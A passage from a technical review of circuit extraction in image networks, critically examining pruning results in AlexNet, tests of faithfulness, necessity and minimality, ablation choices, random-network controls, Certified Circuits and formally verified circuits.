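These failures reflect the ranking as much as the filters. A method that kept or deleted whole paths could never break a circuit in this way, and might find good small circuits for some of the filters that scored 0. Even unbroken circuits contain kernels whose output never reaches the filter, and removing these shrinks the circuit without changing what it computes.

The make-up of a circuit also depends on how one compares kernel scores between layers. For 20 filters in the sparse AlexNet, circuits with 10% of the relevant kernels contained almost all the kernels of the first layer. When Hamblin and colleagues rescaled the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1 before choosing kernels, circuits of the same size contained only 35–60% of the first layer's kernels. Across the networks they tested, rescaling preserved some filters better and others worse. So a filter can have two different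 circuits of the same size, with no general reason to prefer one over the other.

### Thirteen kernels for one filter

In the most striking single result, Hamblin and colleagues reduced the 12,864 kernels behind *conv3:56*, a filter in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, to a circuit of 13, about 0.1%. The circuit's responses correlated highly with the filter's over the 2,000 photographs. All 13 kernels fit into one diagram that runs back to the pixels, so nobody has to choose which weights to leave out.

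In the diagram, each point is a filter and each line is a kernel. A thicker line means a higher ActGrad score, and the colour shows the average sign of the kernel's weights. Next to each filter is a feature visualization made from the circuit alone, so it shows only what the 13 kernels can compute. Olah and colleagues made such images from the whole network.

A filter that has lost all its kernels still outputs its bias, so it can still affect later layers while appearing to have no input. The researchers remove such filters completely from the circuits they draw. In tests on the sparse AlexNet, removing them made a difference only for circuits with less than 10% of the kernels. The difference was usually small, and occasionally an improvement.

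Judging by the thickest lines, the filter seems to detect a magenta dot in the middle right of its field of view. The visualization made from the whole network is much more elaborate, and Hamblin and colleagues point out that anyone who saw only that image might think the filter's function was far more complex.

The mismatch has two possible explanations. The filter may be a simple colour detector, and the elaborate image may come from the optimisation, which can activate thousands of weak kernels at once in a way that photographs never do. Or the filter may respond to something more complex that is rare in photographs, and the pruning removed it. A high correlation over 2,000 random photographs fits both explanations, since most of the variation between those photographs could come from how much magenta they contain. The visualization of the circuit cannot distinguish them either, because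 13 kernels can hardly produce anything elaborate. Synthetic images, like those used on the curve detectors, would be a better test. One could show the intact filter a magenta dot in the right place, then move it, recolour it, and add the patterns from the elaborate image. If the circuit is a good account of the filter, only moving and recolouring the dot should change the filter's response much.

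### A circle detector and its parts

Hamblin and colleagues used synthetic images to study another AlexNet filter, *conv4:53*, which appears to detect concentric circles. They wanted to know whether the network assembles circles from curves, and whether it needs different curves for circles of different sizes. To find out, they extracted subcircuits, which are smaller circuits that preserve a filter's response only to chosen images. They scored the kernels as before, but only on those images, and used the gradient of one particular activation instead of the gradient of the sum over the grid.

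The researchers drew quarter-circle arcs with different radii, rotated to different angles. The intact filter responded positively to most of them, with regular peaks and troughs as the size and angle changed. The researchers extracted a subcircuit for an arc at one of the peaks and tested it on the whole set. It still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A second subcircuit, extracted for a peak at a different angle, showed the same pattern around that angle.

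The two subcircuits had an overlap below 0.1, where overlap is the number of kernels they share divided by the number of distinct kernels in the two combined. For example, two subcircuits of 100 kernels each that share 18 have an overlap of 18/182, or just under 0.1. Some sharing would occur by chance, but a low overlap at least rules out that they are nearly the same set of kernels.

The subcircuit stops responding to other angles partly because of the method. Kernels score highly if they are active for the chosen arc, so kernels that respond only to a different orientation score close to zero and are removed. The subcircuit's response to larger arcs is more informative, because the kernels were selected using only one small arc. This response suggests that the network reuses the same kernels to detect arcs of different sizes.

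The intact filter responded negatively to right-angled corners of every size and orientation, even though a corner touches the matching arc at both ends and might be expected to excite a circle detector slightly. Subcircuits extracted for particular corners preserved this inhibition across sizes, and two subcircuits for corners at different orientations again had an overlap below 0.1. Some of the filter's kernels therefore suppress its response to corners, which helps it distinguish circles from squares. Negative weights in the curve detectors similarly exclude shapes that would otherwise activate them.

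A subcircuit for one corner also inhibits the same corner after a quarter turn. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that this happens because kernels slide across their input. A corner consists of a horizontal and a vertical line, and after a quarter turn it still does, with one of the lines shifted. A kernel that detects horizontal lines does so at every position, so the same two line detectors respond to both corners. After a turn of 45 degrees, both lines are diagonal, and the filter needs other kernels to detect them. Their visualizations of the corner subcircuits support this explanation, as they contain many shifted copies of perpendicular lines.

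The experiment on *conv4:53* shows more than a correlation could, because it identifies which changes to an image the wiring treats as equivalent and which it handles separately. But it covers only one filter and a few chosen peaks. Its images are also bare arcs and corners, without the colour and texture that exposed the weakness of the handmade curve detectors.

### What a high correlation leaves out

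The goal in the pruning problem is to minimize the absolute difference between the circuit's responses and the filter's, but the main results are given as correlations, which are a more lenient measure. If a filter gives 10, 20, 30 and 40 on four images and a circuit gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, their correlation is a perfect 1, although every circuit response is 90% too low. Because Hamblin and colleagues ignore the sign of the correlation, a circuit that gives −1, −2, −3 and −4 would also score 1.

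They defend this by arguing that anyone can easily recover the original responses from such a circuit. This defence holds if the circuit only has to carry the same information as the filter. It is less convincing if the circuit is supposed to replace the filter, because the next layer was trained on values of a certain size.

Pruning also tends to shift a circuit's responses up or down. The outputs of a ReLU are never negative, so even a weak kernel usually has a nonzero average contribution. If 100 kernels each add 0.05 on average, deleting them lowers the filter's sum by 5 on a typical image. When Andrade and Konkle extended the method to circuits for object categories, they noted that a pruned circuit may have a global shift in its activation, and they fit one free number to correct for it. Andrade and colleagues later tried to balance excitation and inhibition by pruning positive and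 negative connections separately. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), which splits a layer's weights into many paths, replaces a deleted path's activity with its average instead of zero.

Errors on rare but strong responses are harder to repair. Imagine a filter whose responses vary with a standard deviation of 1 over all kinds of photographs, but are higher by 4 whenever the photograph contains a particular breed of dog. The sample has two photographs per category, so 2 of the 2,000 get this boost. Now suppose that the circuit reproduces the ordinary variation exactly and misses the boost altogether. The boost adds about 0.016 to a variance of 1, so the correlation is

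$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.016}}\approx0.992.$$

The circuit passes the 0.99 mark even though it has lost the response that a researcher would probably name the filter after. People usually interpret filters by their strongest responses, but a random sample of photographs tests those responses least.

Even without rare cases, a correlation of 0.99 leaves 2% of the variance unexplained. After the best possible rescaling, the circuit's typical error is therefore still about 14% of the filter's standard deviation (the square root of 0.02 is about 0.14). An error of that size hardly matters for deciding whether a filter detects curves, but it could be larger than a small difference between two filters, like the one that separated wolves from huskies.

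Hamblin and colleagues used a stricter measure for subcircuits. A correlation means little over a small set of images that all excite the filter strongly, so they divided the average absolute difference between the circuit's and the filter's responses by the filter's average response. In the example with 10, 20, 30 and 40, this gives 22.5/25 = 0.9, a very large error. They applied the measure to filters such as *conv5:9*, which responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. Reporting it for the 896 filters would have exposed errors of scale and offset, though an average can still hide a few large errors.

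Hamblin and colleagues used the same 2,000 photographs to score the kernels and to calculate the correlations. This inflates the correlations, but probably only slightly, because the method never adjusts a weight and can fit the sample only through its choice of kernels. Andrade and Konkle found that the ranking of weights for a category became stable with as few as four images per category, which suggests that a different 2,000 photographs would produce a similar ranking. The risk of inflation is greater for the few filters that did best at 0.1%, because they were the best of 896 on a single sample.

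Later studies choose a circuit on one set of data and test it on another. Andrade and Konkle test their circuits on 30 new images from each category. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* ranks its paths on training examples, then uses a separate test set to check whether the chosen paths are sufficient and whether they are necessary. The correlations for AlexNet's filters address only sufficiency, because they compare the filter with its circuit. They don't show how much of the response would remain if one deleted the circuit and kept everything else.

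### From some filters to the typical one

Hamblin and colleagues conclude that "sparse circuits exist" in convolutional networks and that these circuits approximate the responses of the targeted features well. The existence of such circuits is well supported, since a few good examples are enough to establish it, and *conv3:56* is one, at least for ordinary photographs.

It is harder to say how much of the network a typical filter needs, because the filters vary widely, as the researchers stress. A median over 60 filters can look good for small circuits even when many of those filters have already lost their response. The only figure that covers all 896 filters is for circuits with half the kernels in the sparse AlexNet.

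These results give only an upper bound on how many kernels a filter needs. If ActGrad finds a good circuit with 5% of the kernels, the smallest good circuit has 5% or less. A better method might also find a good circuit where ActGrad finds none. Andrade and colleagues report that their changes to the pruning procedure gave sparser and more accurate category circuits than earlier approaches, so those approaches could be improved in at least that setting. Some of the dense-looking filters in AlexNet may have small circuits that ActGrad's ranking cannot find.

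The same percentage also means many more kernels in deeper layers. In AlexNet, about 13,000 kernels feed into a third-layer filter, directly or through earlier layers, and about 185,000 feed into a fifth-layer filter. Half of 185,000 is still more than 90,000 kernels, which is no more readable than the full set. Even at 0.1%, a fifth-layer filter would need a diagram with about 185 lines, compared with 13 for *conv3:56*.

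## How can a real circuit be told from an artefact of the method?

A pruning method returns a circuit of whatever size the researcher asks for, even if the network contains no real circuit. A circuit that correlates highly with its filter, like the best ones in AlexNet, can still omit half the mechanism. A thorough enough search might find a convincing circuit even in a network that has learned nothing.

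### Faithfulness, necessity, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness, or sufficiency, is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the full network. Necessity is how much the behaviour degrades when researchers delete the circuit and keep everything else. A circuit is complete if it contains every component that contributes to the behaviour. Researchers can test this by checking that the circuit and the full network still match when any given part of the circuit is deleted from both. A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components.

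These properties come apart as soon as a network has two ways of doing the same thing. Take a filter that fires if either of two earlier filters, A and B, fires:

$$f = 1-\text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$$

On an image where $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the output is 1. Removing either path alone leaves it at 1, and only removing both drops it to 0.

| Circuit | Faithful? | Necessary? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
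| A | Yes, it gives 1 | No, B keeps the output at 1 | No, without A the circuit gives 0 and the network 1 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes, it gives 1 | Yes, the output falls to 0 | Yes | No, either path would do |

When either of two paths is enough to produce an output, a search for the smallest faithful circuit will find only one of them. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) built such an OR gate into a toy transformer and tried three search methods on it. Their method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal barely changes the result. It deleted the first path it came to and then had to keep the second, because the output now depended on it. A method that learns which components to keep also found only one path, along with several irrelevant nodes.

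The third method, which ranks components by a gradient score, found neither path. When both paths are active, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the gradient is 0. ActGrad can miss paths for the same reason.

Tests of whether a circuit is necessary need a comparison, because deleting any large enough piece of a network does damage. Some recent work on language models includes such a comparison. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), deleting the selected circuit from GPT-2 cut accuracy to 1.9%, while the control deletions left it at 87% and 93%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting the circuit cut accuracy to 0% for 69 of 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest. Each of the 75 also outperformed 100 random subgraphs with the same number of edges, but this is a weak test, since a search should beat chance whether or not the circuit it finds is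 real.

Minimality comes in several strengths, which Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate with a toy network of six components. It has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and uses the operation ⊕ (exclusive or), which gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match. The components are

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0.$$

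The network combines all six with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is simply $x_2$.

The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ gives the right output, and deleting any one component breaks it. Someone who tries deletions one at a time will therefore stop there, although deleting $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is enough. Hadad and colleagues call such a circuit locally minimal. The circuit $\{v_2,v_4\}$ is subset-minimal, a stricter standard, because no combination of deletions leaves it working. It is still twice the size of $\{v_1\}$, the smallest circuit of all. (For the weakest standard, under which at least one component has to be indispensable, they offer the first five components as a circuit that meets no stricter one. In fact deleting any of the five breaks it, so it is locally minimal too. $\{v_1,v_6\}$ would have been a correct example.)

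The circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2,v_4\}$ both reproduce the network perfectly, neither has anything to spare, and they don't share a single component.

Stricter standards also require more tests. The number needed to guarantee local minimality can grow with the square of the number of components, which comes to more than 160 million tests for the roughly 13,000 kernels behind a third-layer AlexNet filter. For the weakest standard, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of components, which comes to about 14 tests for the same filter. Ranking kernels by score and keeping the top few, as Hamblin and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee that a circuit meets any of these standards.

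### What to put in place of a missing component

To delete a component, a researcher must choose what the rest of the network receives in its place. Zero ablation supplies zeros, mean ablation supplies the component's average over many inputs, and resampled ablation supplies its value on some other input. The three methods can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

A filter might compute $\text{ReLU}(a+b-5)$, where the input $b$ carries the signal and is either 0 or 3. The input $a$ is either 4 or 6, independently of $b$, so it acts mainly as a constant that offsets the −5. On an image with $a=6$ and $b=3$, the filter outputs 4.

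| Replacement for $a$ | Value supplied | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 5 | 3 |
| Resampled | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 |

With zero ablation, a circuit that contains only $b$ never activates on any image, so $a$ seems essential. With mean ablation, the same circuit's output has a correlation of 0.85 with the full filter's over the four equally likely combinations, so $a$ seems minor. Neither method replaces $a$ with a realistic value, since $a$ is never 0 or 5 on a real image. Resampling uses only realistic values, but it adds noise and makes the result depend on which other images are sampled.

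Conmy and colleagues found that the better kind of ablation depended on the task. They tested ACDC on two small transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs, a form of resampling. Corrupted activations worked better on a task where a language model completes the documentation of a Python function. At the same threshold, zeros gave a circuit of 177 edges that matched the model badly, while corrupted activations gave a better match with only 98 edges. Since no single kind of ablation is reliable for every task, a circuit that holds up under only one kind is suspect.

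Hadad and colleagues tested circuits found by zero or mean ablation in small image networks. They checked whether each circuit still matched the network when the missing components took any value they could reach over a continuous region of images. Depending on the network, 38–58% of the zero-ablation circuits passed, and 33–63% of the mean-ablation circuits. The pruned AlexNet filters were tested only with zero ablation, because a deleted kernel contributes nothing. Some of the kernels in those circuits may be there only to supply a constant.

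### Testing the interpretation as well as the wiring

A researcher can identify the right components of a circuit and still misunderstand what they do. Causal scrubbing, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests the researcher's interpretation by selectively resampling activations. The researcher first states which information each component carries, then replaces the component's activation with the one it produces on a different input that agrees on that information but may differ in everything else. If the interpretation is correct, the behaviour should persist.

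Suppose an early curve detector in InceptionV1 influences a later one only through the position and orientation of a curve. Then replacing the early detector's activation on a red curve against grass with its activation on a grey curve in the same place and orientation against sky should barely change the later detector's activation. If it does change, the early detector was also passing on information about colour or texture, which the handmade curve detectors seem to have lacked. An ordinary ablation could not reveal this, because it only shows whether the early detector has any effect.

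ACDC grew out of causal scrubbing, and Conmy and colleagues say it tests only the simplest hypotheses, in which a path either matters or doesn't. Full causal scrubbing takes a lot of computation because every path through the network may need its own replacement input. In the toy network with 592 kernels behind a filter, 32 × 16 × 3 = 1,536 paths lead from the image to that filter. In the common version of AlexNet, about 3.6 billion paths lead to a fifth-layer filter.

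### Working circuits in networks that have learned nothing

Searching over subgraphs can act as a kind of training. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues showed that networks with random, untrained weights contain subnetworks that classify images well, and that a search can find them. Choosing which weights to keep can have the same effect as adjusting them. For example, twenty random weights between −1 and 1 have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible subsets, and the sum of at least one subset will usually be within a few hundred-thousandths of a target such as 0.7.

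Finding a small subgraph that performs a task does not show that training produced it. The appropriate control is to run the same extraction on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues did this with a two-layer transformer that had learned to continue repeated sequences. They shuffled its weights within each layer, which destroys the behaviour but preserves statistics such as the average size of the activations. Then they searched this "reset" network for a circuit that reproduced the original's outputs.

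All three methods did considerably better on the trained network, which is reassuring. But when they used zero ablation, the gradient ranking and the learned selection could also fit the reset network to some degree. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. The AlexNet circuits were also found with a gradient ranking and zero ablation, although their components are kernels instead of attention heads and the search has a different target.

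Hamblin and colleagues looked for a subgraph that imitates a filter rather than one that performs a task, and a filter with random weights also has a response to imitate. A useful test of their claim is therefore to measure how many kernels it takes to imitate a filter in an untrained network. If a random filter's response still correlates highly with its original response when only 10% of the kernels are kept, then sparse circuits are a property of the architecture or the test images, and finding them in AlexNet is little evidence of what AlexNet learned.

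The way the trained weights are randomised also matters. Fresh random weights remove everything the network learned, including the uneven sizes of its kernels. Shuffling whole kernels within each layer keeps those sizes but scrambles which filters they connect. A filter with three strong inputs and 29 weak ones would have a small circuit in the shuffled network too, even if the strong inputs were unrelated. If the trained network did better than the shuffled one, its connections would be organised as well as uneven in strength. The comparison would be especially informative for the sparse AlexNet, because its extra training deliberately concentrated weight in fewer kernels.

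Hamblin and colleagues used two baselines, random deletion and weight magnitude, and applied both to trained networks. The comparisons in the most extensive recent test of image-class circuits, the Certified Circuits work described below, also use trained networks. It is therefore unknown how much of either study's results an untrained or shuffled network would reproduce.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

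Even in a trained network, several circuits may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or (XOR) function. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 gave the correct answer every time. Each of these could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

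They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. As in causal scrubbing, they swapped internal values between inputs and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms by hand. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network. So tests that intervene inside the network don't guarantee a unique explanation either.

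As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one such explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for a network like AlexNet, which has to distinguish 1,000 categories.

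Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

Some of this abundance comes from how circuits were counted. A working circuit plus one harmless connection counts as another working circuit, and a stricter standard of minimality would eliminate many of these near-duplicates. The test of faithfulness was also lenient, since a circuit only had to give the same yes-or-no answer as the network. Tracking a filter's graded response over 2,000 photographs is harder. But the six-component example shows that stricter criteria alone cannot guarantee a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the sparsest explanation would solve the problem, since it could mean rejecting a completely different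 account because it has one more node.

Rival circuits also explain why search methods can be unstable. ACDC visits the attention heads of a layer in an order that should not matter. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only this order produced substantially different circuits in a language model. Redundant paths in the model would produce this result, because the search deletes whichever path it meets first.

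*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier warnings of the same kind, all from outside vision. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that common measures of faithfulness depend on details of the evaluation. In the same year, Friedman and colleagues found explanations that looked faithful on the data used to find them but failed on other data. A second study by Méloux's group found in 2025 that rephrasing the prompts used to define a behaviour could markedly change the circuit.

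Some circuits are stable across runs. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, three runs with different random seeds and different example sets gave circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1. Such agreement means the result isn't a fluke of one run, but all the runs could still share a bias. For example, if ACDC tests edges in a fixed order, it would keep the same one of two redundant paths every time.

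### Certified Circuits: voting on each channel

Anani and colleagues address the instability that comes from the choice of example images. If a circuit found for crocodiles depends on whether one particular photograph is in the sample, it probably does not represent crocodiles. Their method can be added to any existing circuit search, and it keeps only the components that the search selects consistently across different samples of images.

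The main vision experiments use ResNet-101 and a search that scores each channel by its relevance to a category, then keeps the top fraction in each layer. From a sample of 50 images per category, the method deletes each image with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20, and runs the search on the rest. It does this 1,000 times and counts how often the search selects each channel.

The method adds a channel to the certified circuit if its probability of selection is above a threshold $\tau$ of 0.95, and certifies it as outside the circuit if that probability is below 0.05. In between, the method abstains and leaves the channel out. By a binomial calculation, a channel needs roughly 980 of the 1,000 votes to enter the circuit. The requirement is higher than 950 because the method tests 3,840 channels at once and allows a total error risk of 0.1%.

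The certificate gives a radius $r$, the number of images that someone could add, remove or replace without overturning the vote:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

Here $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting an image, and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula follows from a short argument. A changed image can affect a run only if that run keeps it. The chance that a run deletes all $r$ changed images is $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, so the changes can lower a channel's probability of selection by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A channel that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as

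$$\tau-(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r})\ge 0.5,$$

and solving for $r$ gives the formula. With the values above, $\log 0.55/\log 0.6\approx1.17$, so the radius is 1. One changed image can lower 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, which is still a majority. Two could lower it to 0.31.

A larger radius requires deleting more images. At a deletion probability of 0.99, the radius is 59, but a run on 50 images usually leaves one or none. Anani and colleagues show that circuits with this radius work well once the sample contains 1,000 images per category.

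The proof does not fully support their theorem, which states that the certified decision stays the same. The paper presents this as a guarantee that the circuit remains unchanged, but the proof shows only that a channel's selection probability stays on the same side of one half. Suppose that the search selects a channel in every run, but would reject it in any run containing one particular new photograph. Adding that photograph lowers the channel's probability from 1 to 0.6. That is still a majority, but it is below the 0.95 threshold, so the method would abstain and drop the channel from the circuit. The certificate does rule out a change from clear selection to rejection in most runs.

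In practice the circuits are quite stable. Repeating the voting with 40 different seeds gave an average overlap of 0.973 across 100 categories. When Anani and colleagues reran the search on a different kind of image, certified circuits usually overlapped more with the originals than uncertified ones did.

### Circuits that are more accurate than the network

To measure sufficiency, Anani and colleagues set every channel outside a category's circuit to zero and count how often the network still predicts that category. They report the best result over all circuit sizes.

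| Test images | Full network | Uncertified circuit (channels kept) | Certified circuit (channels kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 (70%) | 0.95 (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 (40%) | 0.94 (34%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 0.20 | 0.73 (40%) | 0.93 (27%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred | 0.57 | 0.72 (70%) | 0.92 (42%) |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the 1,000 categories | 0.81 | 0.93 (70%) | 0.98 (42%) |

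On ImageNet, certification raises accuracy from 0.83 to 0.95 with about half as many channels. Averaging over many runs explains only part of this improvement, because a simpler rule that keeps every channel selected in more than half of the same 1,000 runs does clearly worse than certification. The improvement also depends on the scoring method. With two other ways of ranking channels, certified circuits reach 0.82 on ImageNet, against 0.80 and 0.81 without certification. On a vision transformer, certified and uncertified circuits differ by at most about 2 percentage points.

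Each category's circuit is tested only on images of that category, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get the maximum score of 1 on the crocodile test. On 100 categories with 50 images each, it would be right only 1% of the time. Correcting the accuracy for false alarms would reveal this problem, but the appendix contains no test on images of other categories. The ImageNet result also comes from the same 50 images per category that the search used.

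Several features of the results suggest that false alarms do occur. A faithful circuit should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct classifications. If the network is right on 78% of images and the circuit on 95%, they must disagree on at least 17%. On ImageNet-A, they must disagree on at least 87%, so the circuit wrongly describes how the network handles most of those images.

The ImageNet-O result is even more informative because, according to the paper, the images show objects that belong to none of the 1,000 categories, so every answer is a false positive. Yet the certified circuits score 0.98 there, higher than on any other set. The full network also scores high, at 0.81, so the circuits inherited part of the problem. But they appear to name the target category even more readily than the full network does when the object is absent.

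This can happen because the network chooses whichever category has the most support. Deleting channels that support other categories makes it choose the target more often, even if the evidence for the target has not improved. Anani and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of large circuits to competing or spurious features. Both their explanation and false alarms would produce the same curve. Testing the crocodile circuit on photographs of lizards and logs could separate the two.

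Anani and colleagues also inspected which features certification removes. For digital watches, the channels it kept responded to dials and watch faces, while many of those on which it abstained responded to hands and wrists. They call the wrists spurious, which is fair if the aim is to define a watch. But if ResNet-101 uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful account of the network has to include them.

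These circuits are also much coarser than the kernel circuits in AlexNet. The 3,840 candidate channels are at only four points in the network, the ends of its main stages, and the layers in between run in full. Keeping 34% of the channels identifies which features persist at those four points, but not how those features are connected.

### Proof over a whole region of images

All of these tests use a finite set of images, so a circuit that matches the network on every one of them may still diverge on a nearly identical image. Hadad and colleagues rule this out by proof. They combine the network and the circuit into one larger network that takes a single image and returns both outputs. Verification software then tries to prove that the outputs differ by less than a set tolerance for every image within a small distance of the originals. Their search deletes a component only if the software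 proves that the remaining circuit still meets the tolerance.

They compared this with the usual approach of checking only the sampled images. Each circuit had to match the network on a batch of three images.

| Network's task | Components | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Proven circuit: size | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
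| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

Most of the ordinary circuits fail even though the region allows only slight changes to each pixel. The proven circuits all hold by construction and are only a little larger. So a few well-chosen components can be enough to turn a circuit that happens to match into one that matches reliably.

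The sampled circuits took less than a second each, but proof takes so long that the method is limited to very small networks. In the worst case, the time for exact verification grows exponentially with the size of the network. The largest of the four networks has 72 filters, compared with 1,152 in AlexNet's five convolutional layers.

In the experiments on handwritten digits, the proven circuits grew when they had to hold over a wider region. With pixel changes of up to 0.005, the average circuit contained 14.5 of the network's 31 neurons. At 0.01 it contained 15.8, and at 0.05 it contained 28.8, or 93% of the network.

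## Does the pattern hold in networks other than AlexNet?

Most of the evidence so far comes from AlexNet and InceptionV1. Whether it extends to other networks is three questions that need different evidence. To show that other networks also have sparse circuits, researchers can prune each network separately and check how well small circuits reproduce its filters, without matching anything between networks. To show that the same features recur, they have to find filters in different networks that respond to the same thing, and correlated responses are not enough to establish this. To show that the same circuits recur, they have to match features across several layers and then find the same pattern of weights between them in every network. Olah and colleagues proposed these tests for shared features and shared circuits but acknowledged that they had not yet carried them out.

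### Kernel circuits in four networks

Hamblin and colleagues pruned VGG11, Inception and ResNet18 and found the same pattern as in AlexNet. Sparse circuits could approximate the filters, and gradient scores chose the kernels better than weight magnitude did. This is the only comparison that applies the same kernel-level test to several architectures, so the argument that the pattern is general depends largely on it.

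For VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, the published result is a set of median curves, without a table of values or any measure of spread, so it gives limited information about how the networks differ. The median can stay at 0.95 even if 29 of the 60 filters lose their response completely. AlexNet's filters varied widely at small circuit sizes, and nobody knows whether those of the other three networks vary more or less.

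The samples also cover different numbers of layers. Spreading 60 filters evenly from the third convolutional layer on gives 20 per layer in AlexNet, ten in VGG11, three or four in ResNet18 and about one in Inception. A median over Inception's filters therefore mixes many depths and could hide a steady decline from the early layers to the late ones.

Keeping the same share of kernels also leaves a larger circuit in a network that has more of them. For a filter in the last convolutional layer, keeping 0.1% leaves about 185 kernels in AlexNet, 760 in VGG11 and 1,100 in ResNet18. So even if the three networks had identical median curves, the circuits would be harder to read in the networks with more kernels.

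### Tracing channels instead of kernels

Later studies of larger networks mostly select whole channels, which are fewer than kernels and easier to look at. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, score the link between unit $m$ in one layer and unit $n$ in the next as

$$S_{m\to n}=|a_m|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n\rVert_2}{\partial a_m},$$

averaged over a set of images that share a concept. As in ActGrad, the score is an activation times a gradient, but the target is a unit in the next layer instead of one distant filter. The method then picks a fixed number of units per layer. It starts with a rough guess and sweeps back and forth through the layers, each time keeping the units with the strongest total links to the units already chosen in the neighbouring layers, until the selection stops changing.

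As a check, the team used the method to find five units in each of three layers of InceptionV1, using 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. The 15 units included all four from the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand, and the others also responded to cars. This supports the method but doesn't show that the pattern is general, because both searches looked for car units in the same network.

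A second experiment tested whether such circuits affect the network's output. Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 to classify collages of two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, so they knew which intermediate concepts it should use. Then they cut a concept's circuit in the last three layers. When they cut the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it became about equally likely to choose any category that included a loafer. The cut had removed the sports car concept and left the loafer concept in place, a much more specific effect than general damage to the network.

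In the same experiment, removing units chosen for their large weights had almost no effect. A large weight matters only if the unit it comes from is active on the images being tested. Researchers who trace circuits by hand also start from large weights, so the result is a reason for caution about that method, though it concerns late layers of one retrained network and not the curve detectors.

Rajaram and colleagues' best evidence from another architecture comes from a version of CLIP with residual connections. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and written words can mislead it. For example, it may label a red traffic light as green if the photograph has the word "green" on it. The team used 50 images to find a circuit for text. Removing this circuit, which took out 6% of the edges in one layer, raised accuracy on the misleading images from 3% to 87%. Guessing between red and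 green would give about 50%, so the model must have kept its information about colour.

These experiments test whether a circuit's units are necessary for a behaviour. Rajaram and colleagues explicitly do not require a circuit to account for most of the behaviour, and they don't run their circuits alone. They also fix the number of units per layer in advance, which they call the method's main limitation, so a circuit with five units per layer is small because that number was chosen beforehand.

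### Granular Concept Circuits

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) covers the widest range of architectures: VGG19, ResNet50, ResNet101, MobileNetV3 and several transformers. Its method extracts many circuits from a single photograph, each meant to represent one concept in the picture. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock.

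Each circuit starts from a root, a channel whose response to the photograph is in the top 1% of its responses across all images. The method then looks for connected channels in the next layer by means of two scores. The Neuron Sensitivity Score measures how far each later channel falls when the root is set to zero, as a fraction of the total fall. Suppose that muting the root lowers three later channels by 6, 3 and 1 and raises a fourth by 2. The scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, because the method treats any rise as zero. The Semantic Flow Score compares the images that activate the two channels most:

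$$S_{SF}=\frac{|T_{\text{source}}\cap T_{\text{target}}|}{|T_{\text{source}}|}$$

where $T$ is a channel's set of top images. Channels that pass both thresholds join the circuit, and the search continues from each of them.

To test the result, Kwon and colleagues deleted all the channels in the circuits for a photograph and recorded the average logit, the raw score a network gives a category before turning scores into probabilities. For comparison, they deleted equal numbers of channels at random and from outside the circuits.

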